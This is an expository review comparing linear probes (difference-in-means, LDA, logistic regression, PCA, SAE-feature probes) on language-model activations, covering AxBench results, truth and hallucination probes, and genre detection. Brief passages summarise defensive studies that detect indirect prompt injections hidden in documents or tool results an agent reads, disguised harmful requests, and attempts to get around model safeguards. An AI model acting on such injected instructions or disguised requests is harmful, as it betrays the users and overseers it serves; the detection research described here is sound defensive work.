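Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which a set of vectors varies most. *AxBench* includes a version that takes only the positive examples, subtracts their average and uses the top component as the probe's direction.

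*AxBench* also tests linear artificial tomography (LAT), a method from *Representation Engineering* (2023). In the original version, a researcher puts each text into a template that ends with words such as "The amount of happiness is" and records the activation at the last token. The researcher then pairs the activations at random, subtracts one from the other in each pair, and uses the top principal component of the differences as the direction. *AxBench* rescales each difference to length one before computing the principal component. Labels serve only to choose the layer and to decide which end of the direction is positive. *Representation Engineering* reports that between 5 and 128 texts are typically enough.

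Both methods assume that the concept is the largest source of variation in the data. That is plausible if the texts differ in little else, and *Representation Engineering* found that LAT can work better when the two texts in a pair differ only in the concept. In a mixed collection, the top component may well reflect length, language or topic.

### The same data, four directions

Suppose each activation has two numbers, and the class averages differ by 2 in both. Within each class, the two numbers are uncorrelated, and their variances are 4 and 1. Difference-in-means gives the direction $(2, 2)$. LDA divides each entry of that direction by the corresponding variance and gives $(0.5, 2)$, so it relies mostly on the less noisy second number.

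For Gaussian classes, the AUROC depends on the gap between the average scores and on the spread of scores within a class. With $\delta = \mu^+ - \mu^-$,

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{w \cdot \delta}{\sqrt{2\, w^\top \Sigma\, w}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. For difference-in-means, the gap is $2 \times 2 + 2 \times 2 = 8$ and the variance of the scores is $2^2 \times 4 + 2^2 \times 1 = 20$, so the AUROC is $\Phi(8/\sqrt{40})$, or about 0.90. For LDA, the gap and the variance are both 5, and the AUROC is $\Phi(5/\sqrt{10})$, or about 0.94. No other direction does better on these classes.

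Now suppose the second number stops separating the classes on new text, perhaps because it tracked a word that only the training texts used. The gap shrinks to 4 for difference-in-means and to 1 for LDA, while the spread stays the same. The AUROCs fall to 0.74 and 0.62, so difference-in-means now separates the classes better than LDA. LDA loses more because it gave most of its weight to the second number.

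| Method | Direction | Text like the training data | Second number fails | First number fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDA | (0.5, 2) | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| Difference-in-means | (2, 2) | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| LAT, without rescaling | (0.96, 0.29) | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| PCA on positives | (1, 0) | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.50 |

The reversal isn't a general rule. In the last column, where the first number fails, LDA keeps an AUROC of 0.90 and remains well ahead. The mathematics doesn't determine whether noisy or quiet numbers carry over better to new text, so any preference for difference-in-means on unfamiliar text has to be based on experiments.

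*How well do truth probes generalise?*, an online report, applied eight fitting methods to 18 datasets with Llama-2-13b-chat. Most methods performed about equally well. LDA did better on the dataset it was trained on but was clearly the worst on the others. The probe that generalised best to other datasets used difference-in-means. Marks replied in the comments that he and Tegmark had seen the same pattern with LDA. LDA's poor results may be partly due to a badly estimated covariance, since each probe had only 400 training questions for activations of 5,120 numbers. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, difference-in-means beat logistic regression by about 0.07 on clinical notes.

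In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, Harshith and colleagues (2026) had far more data, between 280 and 600 training examples per dimension. They trained probes on trivia questions to detect whether a model's answer was correct, and tested them on two other question sets with three small models. LDA beat difference-in-means in four of these six tests and lost the two on Qwen2.5-3B, by 0.03 and 0.08.

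### The mass-mean probe

Marks and Tegmark preferred difference-in-means for a different reason. They studied LLaMA-2 models with simple statements such as "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine", and wanted to find the direction along which the model represents truth as well as to classify statements. If a second feature, such as the statement's topic, has a direction that is not at right angles to the truth direction, it adds noise to any score along the truth direction. Logistic regression tilts its direction to cancel that noise, as in the example with correlated numbers above. This improves the classifier, but its direction is no longer the truth direction.

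The difference in means recovers the truth direction as long as the second feature is independent of truth in the data. If the true statements were about Europe more often than the false ones, the difference in means would also contain part of the direction for Europe.

Marks and Tegmark called their method mass-mean probing and gave it two forms:

$$p(h) = \sigma(\delta \cdot h) \qquad \text{and} \qquad p_{\text{iid}}(h) = \sigma(\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} h)$$

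Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and the activations have their overall average subtracted. The plain form is difference-in-means, and the other is LDA. They used the LDA form only when the test statements came from the same dataset as the training statements, and the plain form otherwise. Mass-mean probes were about as accurate across datasets as logistic regression on the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, but less accurate on the 7-billion-parameter model.

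### More dimensions than examples

A probe on Gemma 2 2B can in general separate 2,305 texts however they are labelled, but *AxBench* provides only 144 training texts per concept. Requiring a score of exactly +1 on every positive text and −1 on every negative one gives 144 equations in 2,305 unknowns, which have infinitely many solutions unless the activations happen to satisfy an exact linear relation. By a theorem Thomas Cover published in 1965, a probe of this size has a 50% chance of separating even 4,610 randomly labelled texts.

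When a direction separates the training texts, logistic regression without a penalty never converges. Doubling the weights always reduces the loss, so the weights keep growing, and the direction moves towards the one that leaves the widest gap between the classes. The L2 penalty stops this growth. It also favours directions in which the classes differ by a lot, because separating them by a tiny accidental difference takes large weights.

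LDA breaks down altogether, since a covariance matrix estimated from fewer examples than dimensions has no inverse. The usual remedy is shrinkage, which mixes the estimate with a multiple of the identity matrix:

$$\hat\Sigma_\alpha = (1 - \alpha)\,\hat\Sigma + \alpha\, m I$$

where $m$ is the average variance. At $\alpha = 0$ this is ordinary LDA, and at $\alpha = 1$ the direction is difference-in-means. The Ledoit–Wolf method computes $\alpha$ from an estimate of how noisy $\hat\Sigma$ is.

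A covariance estimate can be poor even when examples outnumber dimensions. Bhandari and colleagues calculate how far off it would be for 3,072-dimensional activations whose true variance is 1 in every direction. With 20,000 examples, the estimated variances range from 0.37 to 1.94, and inverting the matrix inflates the directions whose variance is underestimated. With 1.22 million examples, the range narrows to 0.90 to 1.10. On Llama-3.2-3B, moving from 20,000 examples to the full set raised LDA's AUROC from 0.557 to 0.610.

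Difference-in-means can also overfit, even though it needs no matrix inverse. For example, consider 144 training activations, each consisting of 2,304 independent random numbers with a variance of 1, with half labeled positive at random. The two halves' average scores are about eight standard deviations apart along the difference between their average activations, but the same direction does not separate new activations.

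Researchers therefore choose $C$ or $\alpha$ on a validation set and measure the AUROC on a separate test set. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, also trained their probes on random labels, and the held-out AUROC was 0.500, as expected. A probe confined to three directions, the first of which was the difference in means, outperformed full logistic regression with 200 or fewer training examples but did worse with 500 or more.

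### How far apart are the linear methods in practice?

Lee, Seo and Lim gave three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters a prompt followed by either a truthful or a hallucinated answer, both supplied by the dataset. They trained probes on the last token's activations to tell the two apart. Averaged over three datasets, the AUROC was 0.834 for difference-in-means, 0.920 for LDA with shrinkage, 0.928 for logistic regression without a penalty, and 0.952 for logistic regression with a strong penalty ($C = 0.001$). The value without a penalty is uncertain because another table in the paper lists it as 0.950.

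When they removed the difference-in-means direction from the activations, logistic regression fell to 0.499. They take this as evidence that the signal is mostly a single shift in the average, but a theorem that Marks and Tegmark quote from Belrose and colleagues implies that the drop would happen for any concept. Removing the difference between the two classes' average activations makes those averages equal, and the best linear predictor then gives every text the same score.

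The theorem also helps explain why other methods beat difference-in-means by so much. The class averages differ in only one direction, so the gain of 0.118 must come from weights that cancel noise. Bhandari and colleagues found direct evidence for this. When they shrank the covariance until LDA ignored all correlations, its validation AUROC fell from 0.61–0.77 to 0.52–0.65.

The ranking of methods varies from task to task. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) used probes to predict which way Llama-3.1-8B would resolve a conflict between instructions. At each method's best layer, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on positives and the accuracy on negatives) was 0.81 for difference-in-means, 0.92 for logistic regression and 0.97 for LDA. The three methods also found different directions. In *AxBench*, by contrast, difference-in-means and logistic regression performed about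 equally well.

Difference-in-means tends to give more reproducible directions than logistic regression. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) repeatedly split its topics into two halves, fitted a direction on each half and measured how well the two directions agreed. A score of 1 means they are the same and 0 means they are unrelated. For English text read at the last token, the smaller of its two models scored 0.86 with difference-in-means and 0.52 with logistic regression. With activations averaged over tokens, the scores were 0.72 and 0.18. In Yoruba, both methods scored close to zero at the last token. The study used one fixed penalty for logistic regression, and a stronger one might have made that method more stable.

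Low agreement between two probes' directions doesn't necessarily make either probe a worse detector. If activations hardly vary along some axis, a probe's weight there has little effect on its scores, so two probes can have quite different weights and still rank texts almost identically. The difference in weights does matter for interpreting a probe's direction or adding it to a model's activations.

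### Linear probes against small networks

Besides the papers by Bhandari and colleagues and by Lee, Seo and Lim, two others from 2026 tested whether a small neural network, which can learn a curved boundary, makes a better probe than a linear one. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, Aiersilan (2026) also used supplied answers, with three models and four datasets. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect whether the latest document or tool result an AI agent had read contained a hidden malicious instruction, and tested the probes on kinds of attack, task and agent instruction absent from the training data.

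| Study | Linear AUROC | Network AUROC | Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhandari and colleagues | 0.61 to 0.71 (LDA) | 0.69 to 0.76 | Network tuned at every layer; LDA's shrinkage tuned; logistic regression not tuned |
| Lee, Seo and Lim | 0.952 | 0.952 | Penalty chosen from a range; one network design |
| Aiersilan | 0.904 to 1.000 | 0.908 to 1.000 | One fixed recipe for both |
| Dong and colleagues | 0.964 on average | 0.892 to 0.947 | One fixed recipe; other settings tried only for the linear probe |

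Only Bhandari and colleagues find a clear advantage for the network, and their labels may explain it. They appended the word "True" or "False" to each answer and trained the probe to detect whether that word was right. This prevents a probe from succeeding through cues such as the answer's length, because every kind of answer is positive as often as it is negative. But if the model represents "the answer is correct" along one axis and "the last word is True" along another, the positives lie at two opposite corners of a square and the negatives at the other two. No straight line separates them, and both classes have the same average, so difference-in-means finds no direction. A linear probe can succeed only if the model has already combined the two facts, whereas a network can combine them itself. The network's lead of 0.05 to 0.10 may therefore come partly from its own computation, a possibility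 that Bhandari and colleagues do not rule out.

Poor tuning is a less likely explanation for that lead. The network's learning rate and batch size were tuned at every layer, but adjusting LDA's shrinkage changed its AUROC by at most 0.010. Logistic regression, with $C$ fixed at 1, had a validation AUROC of 0.728 on Gemma 2 2B, compared with 0.767 for LDA. With 643,000 training examples the two should be close, so the optimiser may have stopped too early.

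In Aiersilan's study, the AUROCs of the network and the linear probe were within 0.01 of each other in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. In six of the 12, both were 0.997 or above, which left little room for a difference. In the other six, each test set had only about 80 items, which gives an AUROC near 0.91 an uncertainty of roughly ±0.06. The results rule out a large advantage for the network on these datasets but not one of a few hundredths. The shared training recipe may also have suited the network better. On a synthetic dataset the two had practically the same AUROC, so they ranked the items about equally well. But with a cut-off of 0.5, the network classified 98 to 99% of items correctly and the linear probe only 91 to 96%, because training had left the linear probe's cut-off in the wrong place.

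Dong and colleagues' result favours the linear probe, but they trained every design with the same learning rate, batch size and number of passes through the data. They tried other learning rates and batch sizes only for the linear probe, whose AUROC ranged from 0.912 to 0.974 depending on these settings and the layer. A network might improve as much if they tuned its settings too. Their test was also harder because it used unfamiliar attacks and tasks, and a flexible probe has more ways to fit peculiarities of its training data.

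Lee, Seo and Lim show that changing a single setting can change which method scores higher. On instruction-tuned versions of their three models, a network reached an AUROC of 0.950. Logistic regression reached 0.935 with $C = 1$, the default in a widely used software library, and 0.957 with $C = 0.001$.

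## How well can linear methods detect an arbitrary concept?

Most of the comparisons above concern a single property, such as truth or hallucination, that researchers had a particular reason to study, so they are weak evidence about how a probe would do on a concept picked more or less at random. *AxBench* comes closer to testing that, with 500 concepts that no researcher chose individually. It uses activations from layers 10 and 20 of Gemma 2 2B (38% and 77% depth) and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma 2 9B (48% and 74% depth).

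### One concept, from label to score

The concepts come from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a network that learns, without labels, to rebuild each activation $h$ from a few directions $d_i$ out of a large set:

$$\hat h = d_0 + \sum_i f_i\, d_i, \qquad f_i = \begin{cases} u_i \cdot h + c_i & \text{if this exceeds a threshold } \theta_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Training rewards a close match between $\hat h$ and $h$ and penalises nonzero $f_i$, so only a few features are active on any one token. A single feature is a linear score with everything below a threshold set to zero. Google DeepMind has released SAEs for Gemma 2 under the name Gemma Scope, and those that *AxBench* uses for the 2B model have 16,384 features each. A feature's label is a short description that a language model generates from texts that activate the feature. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic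 Interpretability* (Rumbelow, 2026) quotes some of the labels in the benchmark, including "references to debugging processes and tools" and "terms related to root in mathematical contexts".

*AxBench* builds a small dataset for each concept label. A language model assigns the concept a genre (text, code or mathematics) and then writes responses to instructions in that genre, some with the concept and some without. Each concept has 144 training texts and about 72 test texts, half of them positive.

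For the concept about roots, a positive text might explain how to solve a quadratic equation, and an ordinary negative might answer an unrelated question. The benchmark also has hard negatives, which use a related word in another sense. One might describe the roots of an oak tree, and a detector that responds to the word "root" in any sense would wrongly flag it.

Difference-in-means averages over all tokens in the positive training texts and all tokens in the negative ones, then uses the direction between the two averages to score every token in a test text. A researcher then has to combine the token scores into one score per text. With 36 positive and 36 negative test texts, there are 1,296 pairs of one positive and one negative text. If the positive text scores higher in 1,226 of them, the AUROC is 0.946, which is also the average for difference-in-means at layer 20 of the 2B model. A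 test this small leaves an uncertainty of about ±0.05 for a single concept, but averaging over 500 concepts reduces it to a few thousandths.

The *AxBench* paper describes both the maximum and the mean as ways of combining token scores, but its published results almost certainly use the maximum. Rumbelow took the maximum over tokens when scoring a new method with the benchmark's own evaluation procedure, and *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) also describes it as the benchmark's rule. The maximum suits a concept that occupies a few words of a longer text, because a single high-scoring token, such as "root" in its mathematical sense, is enough to give the whole text a high score. It suits other probes less well. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* fitted directions for truthfulness and sentiment at the last token of each text in three models, and found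 that taking the maximum over all tokens lowered the AUROC in all six cases, by up to 0.10.

### The results

Stanford NLP maintains a leaderboard with the average AUROC over the 500 concepts in each setting.

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means | 0.948 | 0.946 | 0.955 | 0.921 | 0.942 |
| Logistic probe | 0.940 | 0.946 | 0.933 | 0.942 | 0.940 |
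| ReFT-r1 | 0.952 | 0.965 | 0.966 | 0.869 | 0.938 |
| Prompting | 0.910 | 0.921 | 0.940 | 0.943 | 0.929 |
| SAE, feature chosen with labelled texts | 0.924 | 0.911 | 0.924 | 0.907 | 0.917 |
| Bag of words | 0.909 | 0.931 | 0.904 | 0.912 | 0.914 |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.934 | 0.950 | 0.910 | 0.854 | 0.912 |
| LAT | 0.742 | 0.809 | 0.572 | 0.725 | 0.712 |
| SAE, feature the label came from | 0.735 | 0.755 | 0.631 | 0.659 | 0.695 |
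| PCA | 0.714 | 0.712 | 0.559 | 0.622 | 0.652 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.440 | 0.375 | 0.508 | 0.383 | 0.426 |
| Input × gradient | 0.243 | 0.217 | 0.193 | 0.330 | 0.246 |

*AxBench* introduced ReFT-r1, which learns one direction per concept for both detection and steering. ReFT-r1 has the highest score in three of the four settings, but in the fourth it has one of the lower scores among the supervised methods. The supervised steering vector is a direction trained to make the model write about the concept. The last two methods estimate how much each token's activation influences a classifier's output. One of them, input × gradient, ranks positives below negatives often enough that reversing its scores would give an average of 0.754.

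LAT and PCA do little better than chance at layer 20 of the 9B model, probably because the concept is rarely the main difference among texts that answer many different instructions.

Difference-in-means and the logistic probe have almost the same average only because their differences cancel out. In the 9B model, difference-in-means scores 0.022 higher than the logistic probe at layer 20 and 0.021 lower at layer 31. Between those layers, difference-in-means falls by 0.034 and the logistic probe rises by 0.009.

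Those two columns differ in their concepts as well as their layer, because the SAE at each layer has its own features and the benchmark keeps a separate dataset for each model and layer. Bag of words doesn't use the model, so any change in its score must come from the data. Its score rose by 0.008 from layer 20 to layer 31, which suggests that the layer-31 texts were, if anything, slightly easier to classify. The drop for difference-in-means therefore probably has to do with the activations. Noise that is more uneven across directions in the later layer would cause such a drop, but the benchmark doesn't test that explanation, and the 2B model shows no such drop.

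These are rankings for detection only. In the benchmark's steering test, the logistic probe comes last.

### What word counts can do

The bag-of-words classifier learns a weight for each word and uses only how often the words occur. It reaches an average AUROC of 0.914 without access to the language model. Difference-in-means puts 5.8% of positive-negative pairs in the wrong order, compared with 8.6% for bag of words, so using the model's activations removes about a third of the errors. At layer 31 of the 9B model, difference-in-means has an AUROC only 0.009 higher than bag of words.

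An AUROC of 0.94 on *AxBench* is therefore good evidence that a linear probe can find texts written to contain a named concept, but much weaker evidence that the model represents the concept as something beyond its typical vocabulary, because a method that uses only vocabulary does nearly as well. That method probably does well partly because of how the benchmark makes its texts. Many SAE labels describe a set of words or phrases, and a language model that has to include a concept in a short text is likely to use the obvious words for it.

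PoolBench is harder, and the best method averaged only 0.78. Agarwal requires every concept to span at least three source domains, so that a probe can't succeed by learning one domain's vocabulary. The probes do worse than in *AxBench* even though they train on 700 texts per class, nearly ten times as many. The models and methods also differ, so we can't attribute the drop to the concepts alone. Still, the negatives for the five hardest concepts lacked the telltale words, as one would expect if probes often depend on such words.

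Half of the texts in *AxBench*'s main test are positive, but another version has 100 negatives for each positive. Adding negatives of the same kind lowers F1 but leaves the AUROC unchanged. If the scores of positives and negatives follow bell curves of equal width and the AUROC is 0.94, the best possible F1 falls from about 0.87 on balanced data to 0.38 with 100 negatives per positive. At the threshold that gives an F1 of 0.38, the probe finds just over a third of the positives, and about 60% of the texts it flags are negatives.

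### Are the labels at fault, or the features?

The SAE's average of 0.695 is surprisingly low given that the concepts are descriptions of its own features. For example, the benchmark detects "terms related to root in mathematical contexts" using the feature that received this label. This should give the SAE an advantage over every other method.

A label can describe something that the feature doesn't respond to, or it can be too broad. As an example of a label that is too broad, suppose the root feature is active only on square roots, which appear in 40% of the positive texts and in none of the negatives. All the other texts score zero. The feature ranks 40% of the positives above every negative, and the other 60% tie with the negatives, so its AUROC is $0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.70$, even though it never fires on a text without the concept.

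*AxBench* includes an SAE variant that ignores the features' automatic labels. For each concept, it computes every feature's AUROC on the 144 training texts and keeps the best feature. This raises the average AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917 and closes 90% of the gap to difference-in-means. The best of 16,384 features unrelated to the concept would reach a training AUROC of only about 0.69 by chance, so the selected features are mostly real detectors. Most of the SAE's poor result therefore comes from using automatic labels to match features to concepts. *MAxBench* (2026), a later benchmark, also selects SAE features with labelled data, on the grounds that a single feature may not correspond cleanly to the target concept.

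A researcher who has 144 labelled texts can compute the difference in means directly, without an SAE, and get a slightly higher AUROC, which weakens this defence of SAEs. The variant also has about the same AUROC as bag of words (0.917 against 0.914).

Rumbelow's results suggest that having to choose from a ready-made set of detectors doesn't fully explain the remaining gap. Rumbelow groups activations into regions without labels, each around one observed activation, and uses the labelled texts only to pick one region per concept. A text's score is the highest cosine similarity between any of its tokens and the region's average. At layer 20 of the 2B model, the best version has 5,796 regions and an AUROC of 0.937, compared with 0.911 for the selected SAE feature and 0.946 for difference-in-means. Rumbelow tried five region sizes, so the best result somewhat overstates the method's performance,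 but four of the five beat the selected SAE feature.

The true features of real models are unknown, so it is hard to tell whether a weak result is due to the SAE or the test. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) avoids this problem by using synthetic activations built from known features. Logistic probes reached a mean F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features, while the best SAE design reached about 0.88. *SynthSAEBench* concludes that the gap reflects a real limitation of current SAEs, not noise in the evaluation. The labels were perfect, so label noise can't explain the gap, but the probes did benefit from those labels and from training on well over a million activations.

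*Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026) tested an even simpler baseline. It used 600 labelled texts to select either one SAE feature or one coordinate from a singular value decomposition, a standard matrix factorisation that involves no SAE training. On 1,200 other texts, the coordinate had the higher AUROC in all 18 comparisons, by 0.0002 to 0.184. However, the 18 comparisons reuse nine coordinate results, and the SAEs had only 1,024 features each, so this is weaker evidence about large SAEs such as Gemma Scope than it looks.

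### Probes built from many SAE features

Detecting a concept may take more than one SAE feature, and a probe can combine several. Before 2025, there was good reason to expect such a probe to work better than an ordinary one. An ordinary probe has thousands of weights, so it can fit accidental differences between the positive and negative texts. If SAE features match the concepts a model uses, a probe restricted to a handful of them should fit fewer of these differences and be more accurate on unfamiliar text.

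Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this argument by detecting prompts in which the user wants help with something harmful. They used activations from layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, with 4,046 prompts for training and 1,014 for validation. Another 3,850 prompts came from other datasets and included new ways of disguising a harmful request, as well as harmless tasks applied to harmful-looking text. The label depended on what the user wanted, regardless of whether the model would refuse.

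An ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. The best single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data well. Probes on about 20 SAE features fit it and did well on held-out prompts of the same kind, but they were clearly worse than the ordinary probe on the unfamiliar prompts. The team had predicted the opposite. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

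The team also fitted ordinary probes to the SAE's reconstruction $\hat h$ instead of the original activation $h$. These probes can use every direction preserved in the reconstruction, so a limit on the number of features can't explain any drop in performance. Performance fell by only 0.002 on familiar test prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. Evidently, the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct helps probes generalise.

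The experiment favours the ordinary probe in one way. In an early version, one of the best SAE features for telling the two classes apart seemed to respond to question marks. The team found that only the harmless prompts contained questions, and removed this and other formatting differences before the final comparison. Otherwise, the ordinary probe would presumably have learned these differences too and generalised less well.

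Smith and colleagues are unsure why the SAEs did worse. The model may not represent "harmful intent" as a few simple concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would have no small set of features for it. Alternatively, the SAE may have learned the right concepts badly or missed some of them. A sparse probe may also pick up accidental patterns as easily as real ones, because the SAE has features for both. Their team still made improving SAEs a lower priority after this result and similar ones elsewhere.

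A single task with a near-perfect baseline leaves an SAE little room to improve. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader test in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, using 113 binary classification datasets. They expected SAE probes to do best where a good ordinary probe is hard to learn (*Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*), so they also tested them with little training data, with very unequal classes, with some wrong labels, and with test texts that differed from the training texts.

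SAE probes outperformed ordinary classifiers, such as logistic regression, on some individual datasets. To test whether this was useful in practice, Kantamneni and colleagues built ensembles of ordinary classifiers and then added SAE probes to them. The larger ensembles did not consistently score higher, as they should have if SAE probes had strengths that the ordinary methods lacked. According to Smith and colleagues' account of the results, SAE probes had an advantage only when many labels were wrong or, possibly, when there was very little data.

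Kantamneni and colleagues also looked for less direct benefits of SAEs. One SAE feature predicted whether a sentence was grammatical about as accurately as the official labels of a well-known dataset, because so many of those labels were wrong. But ordinary probes could also expose wrong labels and accidental patterns, for instance if one looked at the texts they gave the highest scores.

### The case for SAE probes

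Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, reached a more favourable conclusion. Their tasks included detecting toxic comments in five languages and detecting attempts to get around a model's safeguards. They summed each SAE feature over all tokens in a text, set the sum to 1 if it was above 1 and to 0 otherwise, and fitted logistic regression to the results. This gave a macro F1 above 0.8 and beat both word counts and an ordinary probe.

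But that ordinary probe read only the last token, while the SAE probe used the whole text, so the difference in their results could come from the SAE, the extra tokens or both. Kantamneni and colleagues tested these separately. SAE probes improved when they could use every token, but an ordinary probe that learns how much weight to give each token removed most of their advantage. Gallifant and colleagues' classifier is also not linear in the activations, because the SAE applies thresholds and its outputs are converted to zeros and ones. It is more like a small neural network whose first layer was trained without labels.

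Goodfire's *Rakuten SAE probes for PII detection* argues that the negative studies may have underrated SAEs for practical work because they used well-defined tasks, good labels and little distribution shift. Good labels do favour ordinary probes, but the studies did not use these conditions in every test. Kantamneni and colleagues deliberately corrupted labels and changed the test distribution, and Smith and colleagues' SAE probes fell furthest behind on unfamiliar prompts.

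The results are more mixed for a subtler concept. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) tried to detect whether a model had enough information to answer a question. They used 2,000 questions about short passages to select features from SAEs with about 131,000 features each. On other questions from the same dataset, the best features were right about 80% of the time and an ordinary probe about 90%. On four other datasets, the accuracy of both varied widely. On one of these, which contained questions about real and invented celebrities, a few of the selected features did well while the ordinary probe did badly. Combining more features helped on the original dataset, but on the others it did no better than the best single feature.

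Heindrich and colleagues also found that the SAE contained good features for some of the other datasets. The search had missed them because they didn't stand out on the original questions. A better way of choosing features might help, but an ordinary probe doesn't require choosing them at all.

All these tests start with a concept that somebody has already named and labelled, which suits an ordinary probe best. An SAE doesn't need labels, so it can reveal properties that nobody thought to look for, as it did with the question marks. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* uses SAE features to compare collections of text. One comparison, of responses from different language models, showed that Grok-4 clarifies ambiguities more often than other models. Once a researcher has found a property this way, they can label it and train an ordinary probe to detect it.

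## Can a text's genre be read from activations?

A text's genre depends on the whole text, and often no single word settles it. A news report and an opinion column about the same election, for example, share much of their vocabulary. In *Beyond Tokens in Language Models*, Benito-Rodriguez, Nasufi and colleagues (2025) tested whether simple classifiers could recognise genre from the activations of Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Their best macro F1 was 0.98 on text written by a version of the same model and 0.71 on web pages. The 0.98 probably overstates how well a probe would do on new texts, and the 0.71 is close to the score of classifiers that use word counts on a similar task.

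### The experiment

For the model-written collection, the team wrote 68 prompts meant to produce different genres. They then had Mistral-7B-Instruct, the chat version of the model, write similar prompts, for a total of 669. One was for a story about a person who builds a machine that can predict the future. The chat model answered each prompt in up to 500 tokens. GPT-4 Turbo then cut the answers into chunks, most of them paragraphs, and labelled each chunk as instructional, explanatory, speech, narrative or code. Human reviewers removed mislabelled chunks.

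The paper reports 3,914 chunks, but its category table lists only 3,238: 1,159 instructional, 699 explanatory, 548 speech, 542 narrative and 290 code. The other 676 probably have no genre. An appendix shows that GPT-4 could also choose a sixth label, "other", which it gave to a story's title, a sentence cut off at the token limit and the line that introduces a piece of code. The reviewers may also have thrown out some of the 676.

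The web pages come from the Corpus of Online Registers of English (CORE), whose compilers ran many pseudo-random Google searches to get a fair sample of what people find online. CORE has eight broad registers, which are split into narrower subdivisions. Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues merged the subdivisions into eight classes of their own, such as news report, opinion and personal blog, and gave each of 23,323 pages a single label.

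They then used the same method on each collection. They ran each text through Mistral-7B and averaged the activations over its tokens, at every layer, for the residual stream and for the attention and MLP outputs. They standardised the averages and fitted a range of classifiers from the scikit-learn library with default settings. They trained each classifier on 80% of the texts and scored it on the other 20%. Scores rose with layer depth in both collections. As a control, they repeated everything on a copy of Mistral-7B with random weights, and the scores were lower.

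### What else could produce 0.98?

Each prompt yielded about five labelled chunks on average, and the paper does not mention keeping the chunks of one answer on the same side of the split. If the split was random, a test chunk from a five-chunk answer had at least one sibling in the training set 99.8% of the time. The tale about the prediction machine shows why this matters. Its hero is called Archimedes, and the name occurs in all five of its labelled paragraphs, four of which have the label "narrative". A probe that had merely learned to associate Archimedes with narrative would get most of these paragraphs right. (The fifth, in which Archimedes starts building the machine, has the label "explanatory", although many readers would call it narrative too.)

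Keeping whole answers together would only partly solve the problem. The chat model wrote most of the prompts by imitating the original 68, so many answers probably closely resemble others in the collection. A stricter test would hold out whole groups of similar prompts.

A probe may also be detecting genre from layout. Code is full of brackets and semicolons, and speech is often in quotation marks. *Modelling trajectories interim results*, the team's summary of the project, calls one of the five classes "list" where the paper uses "instructional", which suggests that many instructional chunks were numbered or bulleted steps. A probe could detect those from digits and line breaks. Smith and colleagues had to remove differences of this kind from their harmful-prompt data to compare methods fairly, but the genre paper doesn't describe doing so.

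Topic is harder to rule out because it depends on the prompts. If the requests for code are about shapes and sorting while the requests for stories are about inventors and animals, a probe that detects only topic will appear to detect genre. Requesting every topic in every genre, including a fable about a sorting algorithm and a manual for the prediction machine, would fix this.

A probe that does better on the trained model than on the random one could still rely on spurious correlations, though Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues argue that it does not. A model with random weights still gives each token its own embedding, so the average over a chunk reflects how often each token occurs, and a probe on such averages works much like a word-count classifier. Doing better than that probe shows that training made the genres easier to tell apart. But training does the same for topics, so the comparison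 can't show whether the probe is using genre or topic.

The team's summary is more cautious than the paper. In it, the team calls the gap between the trained and random models surprisingly small and says the probes seem to rely more on spurious correlations than on meaning. The summary also swaps the two main scores, giving 0.98 for CORE and 0.71 for the model-written text. The paper's version is more plausible because its discussion of the results depends on CORE being the harder collection.

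The 0.98 is the best of many test scores, which is another minor reason for caution. Mistral-7B has 32 layers, so with two kinds of activation, even five classifiers would give 320 scores. Picking the highest probably inflates the result by no more than about 0.01, because there are about 650 test chunks and the scores are so close to 1. The best classifier also may not have been linear, since scikit-learn's standard classifiers include decision trees and nearest-neighbour methods.

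The rise in score with depth is the best sign that the probes detect something beyond word counts. The averaged embeddings already contain the counts, so any improvement in later layers must come from the model's processing. That processing might detect genre, or it might only make the same vocabulary easier for a simple classifier to use. A word-count classifier trained on the same split would have helped distinguish these possibilities, but the paper doesn't include one. Under a stricter test, code would surely remain easy to recognise, but the score would most likely fall for explanations and instructions, which often share both topic and wording.

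### Why web pages are harder

The genres in the model-written collection are almost guaranteed to be distinct, because the prompts asked for them. Web authors had no such instruction, and a single post on a personal blog can report an event, argue about it and recommend a product. Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues also used a separate embedding model to plot both collections. The model-written genres formed partly distinct clusters, while the CORE classes overlapped so much that their clusters were hard to distinguish.

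People find the pages hard to classify too. Four annotators labelled each page in CORE, and *Exploring the role of lexis and grammar for the stable identification of register* (Laippala, Egbert and colleagues, 2021) used only the pages on which at least three agreed about the narrow register. This left 25,176 of 48,571 pages, or 52%. Agreement on eight broad classes would be higher, but many pages would still have no clear answer. When two annotators choose narrative and two choose opinion, the page may well be both, and if each page can have only one label, a sensible prediction can count as an error.

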